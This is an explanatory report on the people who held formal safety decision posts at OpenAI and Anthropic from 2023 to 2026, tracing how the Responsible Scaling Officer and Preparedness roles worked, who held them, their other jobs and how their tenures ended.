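# Who has held safety decision roles at frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

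## What a designated safety decision role is

A designated safety decision role is a post or committee seat whose holder formally takes part in deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. Such roles exist at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability. These companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI.

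The roles grew out of safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for, what protections those capabilities require and who decides. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the idea forward in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all drew on these voluntary frameworks, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

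Most frameworks use thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a person with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must then have working safeguards before release. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could for instance help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further work until it has specified them. When METR compared the frameworks of the seven companies named above, all had some condition for halting a release, but Amazon and xAI had none for halting development.

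Much of a safety decision depends on judgement. OpenAI's framework calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, rather than a threshold read from a test score. Anthropic's early RSPs listed required controls for each level of danger, but the company now finds such lists too rigid for future models. It prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Somebody has to accept or reject that argument, which takes more judgement than checking a list of controls, so it matters who that person is and what other duties they have at the company.

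The frameworks have produced three kinds of role. Anthropic has a single officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who carries out the RSP and approves model decisions with the chief executive. OpenAI has a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes recommendations to leadership, according to OpenAI (2025). Both companies also have overseers above management. OpenAI's are the directors on the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Anthropic's are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no shares in the company and elect part of that board.

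### One model, from test results to release

Suppose OpenAI wants to sell access to a new model. Staff run automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous capabilities and put the scores into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the SAG. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, or a laboratory study by outsiders.

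If the SAG finds that a model has reached the High threshold for biology, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. Under the framework, it should keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

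That refusal is only advice. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Management can also decide without hearing from the SAG, so the group cannot, in the framework's word, "filibuster". Management also appoints the group's members and chair. Above management, the SSC can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" holding an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The Preparedness Framework itself does not require a launch to wait for the board, so a director who wants to stop one has to know about it in time.

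Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own specialists would assess the same model's dangers and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues would then critique. The report and critiques would go to the chief executive and the RSO, who together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. On a plain reading, both must approve, so the RSO can block approval, which no member of OpenAI's SAG can do. However, the policy has no rule for resolving a deadlock between the RSO and the chief executive, who runs the company.

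Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, so a model released between reports depends on the RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions. The board and the LTBT normally receive the Risk Report and the decision after the two executives have approved it. Both bodies must explicitly approve the report, and can therefore veto it, only when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its own models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

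OpenAI's procedure was tested in August 2026, when the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. The framework prescribes a complete halt to development for a Critical model without specified safeguards, and OpenAI's pause was less than that. But the company lost time and money, and the pause is good evidence that a framework can delay work. It provides little evidence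 about who makes such decisions because, as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had not said who made this one.

### Leaders of safety research

Press counts of the "safety leaders" who have left OpenAI tend to combine people whose posts were close to release decisions with people who led research and advisory teams. A July 2026 Gizmodo list includes the heads of such teams alongside Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Heidecke was closer to release decisions because, under the Preparedness Framework, the leader of the safety organisation oversees the framework in partnership with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). TNW likewise counts the Preparedness team as the third safety structure OpenAI has dismantled, although the first two had no formal part in approving models.

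Most of the confusion comes from three teams that OpenAI has dissolved. Superalignment, under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, researched how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 and folded its work into wider research, Fortune (2024) reported. AGI Readiness, under Miles Brundage, had the job of advising the company on how ready the world was for AI of about human-level intelligence, according to Quartz. Brundage announced that the team was ending when he resigned in October 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Mission Alignment, a team of seven under Joshua Achiam, promoted OpenAI's stated mission from September 2024 until early 2026, when the company disbanded it and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist.

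None of the four people who led these teams got a formal vote on releases from that job. According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, made a new Preparedness team and the SAG responsible for overseeing safety measures and decisions. The Head of Preparedness, who led the team assessing catastrophic risks, therefore counts as a role-holder, and Leike does not. The 2025 version, which was in force for most of Mission Alignment's existence, divides the decision among the SAG, management and the board, with no part for Achiam's team. OpenAI's management could still have appointed a research head to the SAG, but that person's formal role in the decision would then have come from the SAG seat.

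The research leaders may well have had more influence than some people with a vote. When Leike left, he complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". This is serious testimony about the company's priorities and how much weight safety advice carried there, but it is much less relevant to who had the authority to stop a model.

### What to record about each holder

Four facts make the holders comparable across companies. The first is the date and manner of appointment, because a chief executive who chose an officer can usually replace that officer too. The second is any dual post, meaning a second job in research, product or management. The third is length of service, which shows whether the holder stayed long enough to see more than a model or two through the process. The fourth is how the holder's time in the post ended. The holder may have left the company or been reassigned,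 or the company may have abolished the post. A reassignment is easy to miss from outside because nobody has resigned.

Dual posts are a concern because a person who must be willing to delay a model should not have another job that goes better when the model ships. A delay hurts the holder's own results if the second job is in product, and the holder may be judging their own team's work if it is in research. Time is also a problem, since a busy manager will usually put a launch ahead of a safety report. When Heidecke left in July 2026, for example, OpenAI gave his role to an executive in charge of both research and safety teams, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

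Taking away a safety officer's second job would remove one source of pressure, but pay and shares affect full-time safety staff as well. Employees of these companies commonly hold shares, which gain value when products sell. Under Anthropic's policy, neither an external reviewer of its Risk Reports nor anyone above that reviewer in their own organisation may hold a financial interest in the company. The RSO is under no such rule, although the reviewer only comments and the RSO approves. The same policy states that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

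Companies have reasonable grounds for giving the role to a senior insider. A senior executive can get a meeting with the chief executive, move staff onto a neglected problem and enforce a refusal, while a specialist three levels down may not be able to do any of this. Somebody who works on the models also knows where the tests are weak. Anthropic now restricts its fully unredacted Risk Reports to a subset of at least 200 staff, so a reviewer at the edge of the company might not see the material that matters. TNW argues similarly that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, while risk staff who sit with the engineers are close enough to act. When OpenAI reorganised in July 2026, its research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that safety work had become harder to coordinate because models were training faster and release cycles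 had shortened.

These arguments make a strong case for giving the role to a senior, technically able insider, but a weaker one for having that person also hold another job. A company could give a full-time safety officer the same rank and access, and a direct line to the board. The main dispute is whether such an officer would keep enough day-to-day knowledge of the models to be useful, and there is little evidence either way.

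### How good the evidence is

The frameworks are the best evidence of what a role may do, but they seldom name the person who holds it. Names come from company announcements, leaked memos, LinkedIn profiles and spokespeople, all of which have weaknesses. Announcements give the company's reasons but leave out disagreements. Leaks reach the public through reporters, often without the full document. Platformer's exclusive on the end of Mission Alignment was one such report. LinkedIn profiles are useful for start and end dates, but holders write their own entries, can change them at any time and may list a title without saying whether it carried any authority.

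In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. After TNW repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, as it later admitted, a spokesperson said that the team still existed. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agreed that separate senior people now handled biological and cyber risks, so the dispute was partly over whether they still counted as a team. The spokesperson also said that these people reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". A month earlier Gizmodo, following Wired, had given Jain's title as interim head of safety systems, under another executive. Neither account explains whether Jain's job had changed or only the title.

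## The first named officers, 2023 to mid-2024

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and gave it to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. OpenAI followed in October with a Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, and in December it published the procedure the team would work under. In the first year, neither post came with a stated power to approve or block a model. The RSO gained the power to approve model decisions only in the second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024.

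### What version 1.0 asked of Anthropic's officer

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that accounts for better methods. If a test showed warning signs of ASL-3 before the protections for that level were ready, the company would pause training.

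Anthropic (2023) made the RSO, "a designated member of staff", responsible for seeing that these commitments were "executed properly". Every quarter the officer had to report to the board and the LTBT on progress, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and had to tell them sooner about any substantial failure. The commitments went well beyond testing. For example, Anthropic had to put safety terms into its contracts with the companies that distribute Claude and manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

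None of these duties involved approving a model. Version 1.0 relied mostly on rules fixed in advance, and where it left room for judgement, it seldom specified who would decide. If a test for ASL-3 gave a warning halfway through training and the required security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write new tests, and training could restart only after the board had consulted the LTBT and approved the change to the policy. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and convene people "including the CISO and CEO" to decide whether to delete them. The CISO is the head of information security. The RSO could have attended, but the policy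 did not require it.

A critic in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the option of calling a test too cautious let Anthropic "retroactively declare red lines green". This is a fair worry about the analysis, since Anthropic's own employees would do it while the test was holding up their company's model. But it gives too little weight to the board's approval, which Anthropic would have needed before resuming. However, Anthropic's practice was looser than its rule. In October 2024 the company published its first review of how well it had followed the policy. It had used a different set of tests from the placeholders in the original policy, and it conceded that it had been unclear how and where to note such changes.

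Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes some of the first-year "deficiencies" covered in the same review. Staff finished one set of tests three days late. In some other tests, they might have got slightly better performance out of the model by using standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step. The second lapse seems more serious, because a test that understates what a model can do makes it look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that every lapse had posed minimal risk, since its models were still well short of the thresholds. This was the company's own assessment, though it disclosed the lapses voluntarily.

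### McCandlish's other job, and when his name came out

McCandlish was both Anthropic's chief technology officer and its RSO. The 2024 announcement gives both titles and credits him with overseeing the policy's "initial implementation". He may not have been chief technology officer as early as September 2023, when the press called him only a co-founder. His day-to-day technical work is also hard to date. When he became chief architect in October 2025, Anthropic described him as "continuing to lead pretraining", the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had already been leading that work, but possibly not since 2023.

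The conflict of interest is clear enough even without that detail. A pause would have disrupted the work of the technical organisation he helped to run, and a critical quarterly report could easily have been about his colleagues or himself.

Outsiders had little chance to raise this at the time. Anthropic's (2023) announcement of the policy did not mention the officer. McCandlish spoke for the policy that month in an interview for VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, but the article did not identify him as the person responsible for carrying it out. In early November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the British government's AI summit that Anthropic "already" had an officer who ensured compliance and reported to the LTBT. The text of his speech, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, does not name the officer. In May 2024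 the company wrote of "our Responsible Scaling Officer", again without giving a name.

Anthropic named McCandlish as RSO on 15 October 2024, when it announced that Jared Kaplan was succeeding him. Business Insider may have identified him earlier. Wikipedia's unreviewed page *Draft:Sam McCandlish* credits it with describing him as both chief technology officer and RSO in 2024, but gives no month. While he held the post, Anthropic therefore told the public that somebody was checking compliance, but not that this person also ran technology, which was the fact readers most needed to judge the check.

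Having one person serve as both RSO and chief technology officer also mattered inside the company. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) announced that employees could now report breaches of the policy anonymously to the RSO. A researcher who thought a training run had broken the rules would therefore be complaining to the chief technology officer. Anonymity would protect the researcher from retaliation without making the officer any more willing to act.

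Anthropic did not publish the reporting policy. In the comments on *Anthropic Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a reader asked why, and suggested that a company might withhold such a policy because it was weak. An Anthropic employee replied that the text would prove little compared with whether staff felt able to use the policy, and he said they did. The reader largely withdrew the suggestion and proposed that an outside auditor read the policy and publish an opinion. Such a review would have settled the matter with little effort, and someone independent would also have examined who received the complaints.

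### Madry and OpenAI's Preparedness team

Madry joined OpenAI from outside its founding circle. He was known in academic computer science for research on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to resist inputs designed to fool it. This work was useful preparation for a job that was largely testing how models could fail or be misused.

He was on leave from MIT while he held the post. In mid-2024 the university's website listed him as on leave from directing its Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-leading its AI Policy Forum. He kept publishing with his students there, including a January 2024 paper on choosing training data for language models. Public accounts don't make clear whether he had a second research job inside OpenAI while he ran Preparedness, so they don't firmly support calling his a dual post like McCandlish's.

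Madry had a professorship to return to, so he had less to lose than a career employee by giving unwelcome advice, and this could have made him more independent. But as an academic on leave, he may also have been at OpenAI only temporarily, with fewer allies in the company than a founder. The public record of his time in the role shows neither effect. OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024.

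### How the December 2023 framework worked

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 and labelled it a beta. The full text, archived by AGORA, names no individuals. It assigns work to the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), "OpenAI Leadership" and the board, and a model's review would have passed through them in that order.

The Preparedness team would test models for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting valuable weaknesses in well-defended computer systems without human help. Tests would run before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. The team would first measure "pre-mitigation" risk, using versions without safeguards that staff had deliberately tuned for misuse, to find the worst case. It would then measure the risk that remained with safeguards on.

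The results went onto a Scorecard, which rated four dangers from low to critical: cyberattacks, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The model in this example would rate "high" for cyberattacks before mitigation, so OpenAI would have to tighten its security against theft. It could release the model only if safeguards brought the rating down to "medium" or lower. Limiting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard. If a model still rated "critical" after mitigation, OpenAI could develop it further only to make it safer.

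Each month the team would send the SAG, management and the board a report with its evidence and any protective steps it proposed. It could ask for a fast-track review if a severe risk appeared suddenly. The SAG's members came from across the company and were supposed to rotate yearly, and its chair made the group's final decisions. After the group reviewed a case, the chair would forward it to management with a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them, copying the board and the Preparedness team. OpenAI told the group to treat a pause in development or release as "the last resort", though one that might be necessary.

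As in the 2025 version, the chief executive or a delegate then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The board was to receive the relevant documents without having to ask for them.

Madry's Preparedness team designed and ran the tests, forecast future risks and could recommend action, so weak work by the team would have left everyone above it poorly informed. But the framework reserved no release decision for Madry, and it did not clearly give his team the final say on the ratings. The team was responsible for updating the Scorecard, yet OpenAI also listed "approving a change to the Scorecard" among the steps that the SAG's chair might put to management. If that meant changes needed management's approval, the chief executive could have rejected a "high" rating. This gap mattered more than Madry's lack of a vote on releases, because the limits on release depended on the rating.

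### Two posts that reported

Until October 2024 the two posts were more alike than they later became, because both holders supplied information to people who could act on it. The main difference was in how the companies handled a worrying test result, and Anthropic's rules were harder for executives to loosen. Anthropic's rule required a pause after a warning from a test, and changing the rule took the board's approval. OpenAI also had fixed limits on release and development, but it sent proposed changes to its framework through the same chain as any other case, so management could adopt a change and the board would have had to step in afterwards to undo it.

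OpenAI was much clearer about who decided. Its December framework made the chief executive responsible for releases and allowed the board to overrule those decisions. The first RSP set out what was supposed to happen but not always who had to make it happen. The second version filled that gap by giving the final determination to the chief executive and the RSO. The critic quoted above thought this a step backwards, because the safeguard now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" rather than on tests specified in advance. The criticism has some merit, because giving an officer a veto instead of a reporting role strengthens the check only if the rules the officer applies have not become weaker in the meantime.

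The lines of reporting also differed. McCandlish reported quarterly to the board and to the LTBT. Madry's team reported monthly to OpenAI's board, and its report did not have to pass through the SAG first, which made it harder for a committee to soften bad news before it reached the board. But the SAG's chair or management could change how often the reports came. McCandlish also had the advantage of rank, since a co-founder and chief technology officer could take a problem straight to Amodei. Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that "strong executive backing" had been essential to getting safety work done amid competing priorities.

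### What the companies claimed about independence

Anthropic's claims were about the bodies above the officer. Amodei described the LTBT to the summit as "an external panel of experts with no financial stake in Anthropic". McCandlish was franker about the company's own staff. He told VentureBeat that because Anthropic both released models and tested them, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". He defended the rule that the board must approve changes to the policy as a guard against this, even though it could slow the company's response to new dangers. His remark about temptation described the conflict in his own position well, but the article presented it as a problem for the whole company.

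By May 2024 Anthropic was promising "more independent checks over time" and looking to hire a risk manager to develop them. It already had a team, Alignment Stress Testing, whose job was to look for flaws in the company's evaluations and in how it carried out the policy. The team had questioned whether the tests of Claude 3 Opus, released that spring, drew out everything the model could do, and the board received the team's comments. This is the best evidence from the period that criticism from inside Anthropic reached the directors. But because the criticism came from a separate team of specialists, it provides little evidence about whether the RSO was independent.

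OpenAI claimed less independence for its staff. It wanted the SAG to provide "a diversity of perspectives", which concerns expertise more than independence, and it said management would appoint the members and the chair in consultation with the board. It used "independent" for outsiders, promising that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the Scorecard tests. The SAG would set how often the audits took place, and management or the board could also request one.

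Neither company's first policy dealt with the officer's pay, shares or dismissal. Anthropic did not specify who appointed the RSO, for how long, or whether the chief executive needed the agreement of the board or the LTBT to replace the officer. It stressed that the LTBT's members had no financial stake but did not mention the officer's, and a co-founder very probably had a large one. OpenAI had rules for choosing the SAG but none for choosing or removing the head of Preparedness. It did note in its framework that consulting the board was common "for important roles in general", which might have included Madry's. If so, the board could expect to hear about a change of leader but had no stated right to prevent it.

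## The first replacements at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to November 2024

The first holders of both posts left them in 2024 but stayed at their companies. In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from the Preparedness team to research on AI reasoning, after about nine months in the post. OpenAI told only its staff, and the press reported the move the following week. In October Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). McCandlish had held the post for about thirteen months. Anthropic announced the change publicly.

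| Person | Safety post | Time in post | Other job at the company | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | October 2023 to July 2024 | None known | Reassignment to reasoning research |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | July 2024 to spring 2025 | None known | Reassignment |
| Lilian Weng | Joint charge of Preparedness, OpenAI | July to November 2024 | Head of safety systems, then vice president of research and safety | Resignation |
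| Sam McCandlish | RSO, Anthropic | September 2023 to October 2024 | Chief technology officer | Handover to Kaplan |
| Jared Kaplan | RSO, Anthropic | From October 2024 | Chief science officer | Still in post at the end of 2024 |

### How the news of Madry's move came out

OpenAI's leaders told employees about the move in the week of 15 July. On Monday 22 July five US senators wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, with questions about safety. By the next day The Information, a technology news site, had reported the reassignment, and Altman confirmed it on X. He said that Madry was working on a new and very important research project and that others would take over Madry's team "as part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, 2024, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, Reuters).

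CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the decision came less than a week before the senators' letter. The two events were probably unconnected. There is no sign that OpenAI knew the letter was coming, and the senators were responding to press reports from May to mid-July about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. Their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) does not mention Madry.

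The letter shows how little outsiders knew about the post. The senators asked twelve questions, with a deadline of 13 August, including whether OpenAI would honour its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research and whether outside experts could test models before release. They did not ask who led the assessment of catastrophic risks or who approved a release. They also asked how OpenAI was "internally evaluating its progress" on its safety commitments. They wrote within days of OpenAI removing the person in charge of a large part of that evaluation.

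OpenAI's leaders told staff that Madry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", working on the fundamentals of reasoning. But a person who had seen the internal announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. Both could be true, because a research project can be large and important to the company without giving its leader any public responsibility. OpenAI did not publish enough about the job to show whether the move was a promotion.

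The purpose of Madry's work clearly changed. He had tested models for dangerous abilities, and now he was helping to make them better at reasoning, an area his old team would have to test. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, which makes them better at mathematics, coding and logic. They soon became an important commercial product. In February 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) noted that Anthropic had yet to release a rival to OpenAI's o1 and o3. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work. This may well be true, since research on how models reason can also help people control them, but he was no longer in charge of assessing OpenAI's models.

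He never returned to the post. He later left OpenAI to start a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*.

### Who took over Preparedness

Altman wrote that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the team. The Information reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher, would manage much of its work. These accounts are consistent if the executives were answerable for the team and Patwardhan ran it. The newsletter Obsolete later described a similar arrangement in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, with Candela taking over from Madry and Patwardhan managing daily operations.

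Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, gave the team some continuity, as she seems to have joined Preparedness at the start. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a forum post about the team's launch, praises an early member called Tejal. Candela, by his own account, had first become a manager in 2009 and had drifted further and further from hands-on technical work.

This division of labour was sensible for running tests, but it had a weakness when the results were bad. The person closest to the evidence was four years out of university, and she would have needed Candela or Weng to press an unwelcome finding on Altman. Madry had held both technical authority and direct charge of the team, but after July no single person clearly had both.

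Outsiders had trouble keeping track of who held the post. Candela moved to other work in spring 2025 and later called himself the "Former Head of Preparedness" on LinkedIn. But that December, Fortune (2025) still described Madry as OpenAI's previous head of preparedness. Some people inside the company also had trouble following its safety work. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so closed off that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

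### Weng's two jobs

Weng was already head of safety systems when she took joint charge of Preparedness. Johannes Heidecke succeeded her as head of safety systems. The Next Web describes his work as covering model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), automated rewards based on safety rules, and preparedness evaluations. If Weng's responsibilities were similar, she oversaw both the people who built many of OpenAI's safeguards and those who measured whether they worked.

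Under the December 2023 framework, some releases depended on that measurement. A disappointing result would have reflected badly on Weng's own department, and she would have been one of the two executives receiving it. The testers had previously reported to Madry, who did not run that department.

The practical case for Altman's "unifying" was that testers who find a flaw in a safeguard need engineers to fix it, and a shared manager can arrange that quickly. The framework also provided for outside audits, but occasional audits would not have removed the conflict from Weng's daily decisions about which tests to run and how intensively.

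By November Weng's title had expanded to vice president of research and safety. That month she announced that her last day would be 15 November, less than four months after Altman had named her. VOI's *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI* quotes her post, in which she wrote that after almost seven years she was ready to do something new. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* includes her in a long list of safety-minded people who had left. The article is mainly about Richard Ngo, who told colleagues that unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would do good. Weng made no such complaint, so her exit is evidence of turnover but not of a dispute about safety.

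She later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reported that she returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to work on recursive self-improvement, or building AI that builds better AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) treats the return as typical of an industry in which rival companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. With her return, two of the first three people OpenAI put in charge of Preparedness later worked for the company on making its models more capable. People who expect to do such work next have a reason to stay on good terms with the managers whose models they are assessing.

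### How much influence left with Madry

A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Madry had "at a certain point" been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The framework had given Madry no vote on releases, so any power he had must have been informal. The Information called him a onetime ally of Altman in a headline, and Altman would probably have heard a warning from an ally quickly and taken it seriously. A successor would not inherit this kind of influence with the job title.

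The claim is still hard to accept in full. It comes from one anonymous person, speaking about nine months after the event. Weng ran the safety systems organisation, and she, Madry and John Schulman, the head of alignment, were all members of the board safety committee that OpenAI formed in May 2024. Weng and Schulman may have had less of Altman's confidence than Madry did, but both still had standing at the company. The remark supports the narrower point that at least one senior colleague thought Madry's personal authority was rare and that OpenAI had not replaced it.

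Obsolete's *End of an Era*, from October 2024, made the stronger charge that OpenAI had given Madry's safety duties to a different team and "effectively deprioritized" them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's announcement, which named new leaders for the same team, and with Patwardhan's continued presence. The second could be right, because sharing the leadership with an executive who already ran another department suggests that Preparedness had become a smaller part of somebody's job. OpenAI did not publish the staffing or computing budgets from before and after July that would settle the question.

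### Kaplan's larger job

Anthropic announced Kaplan's appointment on 15 October 2024, in the post that introduced the second version of its RSP. The company said McCandlish would continue to focus on his duties as chief technology officer, and gave no other reason for the change.

Kaplan took on a more powerful job than McCandlish had held. Besides approving models with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, he would review major contracts, make sure safety work had enough resources, and settle questions about what the policy meant.

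Some of these powers belonged to the RSO alone. Kaplan could order a full round of tests even if a new model was too slight an advance over the last one to require them. If the tests put the model just below a threshold, he could limit further training until stronger protections were ready. If the model had crossed the threshold and the required protections were late, he and Amodei could approve temporary substitutes, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject. They had to share that plan with the board and the LTBT but did not need either body's consent.

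Anthropic also changed its anonymous complaints procedure, which had sent reports of breaches to the RSO. In the new policy, it promised a way to report the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors. This was an improvement, because the RSO would no longer judge complaints against himself. A complaint about Kaplan's scientific staff would still normally have gone to Kaplan.

It is hard to say whether Kaplan had less of a conflict than McCandlish. As chief science officer, he may have been further from the training schedule than a chief technology officer, but he was still a senior technical executive whose colleagues wanted their models finished. He had the rank to refuse a model, but like McCandlish he was a co-founder and very probably had a large stake in the company, which would have given him a strong financial interest in approving it.

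### How Anthropic responded to its first-year lapses

In the October post, Anthropic also defended its conduct over the lapses from McCandlish's year. It wrote that staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests they finished late, and that the substitute tests were more accurate than the placeholders they replaced. The company concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way of tracking compliance.

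Much of the new flexibility was in areas where Anthropic had struggled. The second policy replaced tests every three months with a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in techniques for getting more out of a model. A fourfold increase in effective compute would still trigger an assessment. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. It also dropped a rule about spending 1 percent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities, and instead required testers to match the effort a realistic attacker might make.

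The largest change was to the tests. Staff would now write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough from danger, rather than specify the tests in advance, and Amodei and Kaplan would accept or reject the argument. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them.

That is a fair account of how quickly the field moves, and an out-of-date test can be worse than none if people trust it. But vaguer rules are also harder to break, so if Anthropic found fewer lapses in later reviews, the reason might be better conduct or just fewer requirements precise enough to miss. Anthropic did promise in the policy to have an outside party review it about once a year. The reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, not judge the substance of its decisions, and so could catch a missing report but not a report whose argument Kaplan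 should have rejected.

### The Head of Responsible Scaling

Kaplan's other job limited his time for the policy, which depended on several teams that somebody had to coordinate. Anthropic said in the same post that it was opening a position for a Head of Responsible Scaling to do this. According to an undated copy of the advert, Anthropic's *Head of Responsible Scaling*, the new manager would lead the team responsible for dangerous-capability tests, safeguards, policy drafting and risk management, and would build relationships with outside testers and governments. Experience in risk management or systems safety was desirable.

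The advertised post would have given Anthropic a manager whose main work was the policy, which neither McCandlish nor Kaplan could be. According to the advert, the manager could only make "key recommendations to leadership" about approving models, and so would not have had Kaplan's power to refuse approval.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced anyone for the position. The closest known hire is Holden Karnofsky, who joined in January 2025 to work on the RSP and on safety planning for highly advanced systems. According to Mathews and Goldman, the company gave his title only as "member of technical staff" and said he reported to Kaplan. He may have done part of the advertised job, but there is no good evidence that he held the position.

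Karnofsky knew the subject well, having co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He was also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and was the brother-in-law and former roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such close ties might make a person franker with the chief executive or more reluctant to embarrass him, but they meant that Karnofsky's work on the policy could not count as one of the "more independent checks" Anthropic had promised in May. The company had not announced the hire, but confirmed it when Fortune asked.

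### What happened to the claims of independence

OpenAI broke no explicit promise by moving Madry. Its framework assigned duties to the Preparedness team without naming a leader, and OpenAI had never said that the leader would be independent of management. The move did show that the job was insecure, because management could reassign its holder without telling the public, and the framework gave the board no stated right to object. There is no evidence that Madry was moved for giving unwelcome advice, but Candela and Weng could see that the post would not protect them if they gave it.

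The new arrangement was also weaker in two ways. Madry had a professorship at MIT to return to and no known responsibility for the safeguards he was testing, while Weng was a long-serving OpenAI executive who was responsible for the safeguards being tested. Candela had no publicly known conflict of this kind, and after November he no longer shared the post with Weng.

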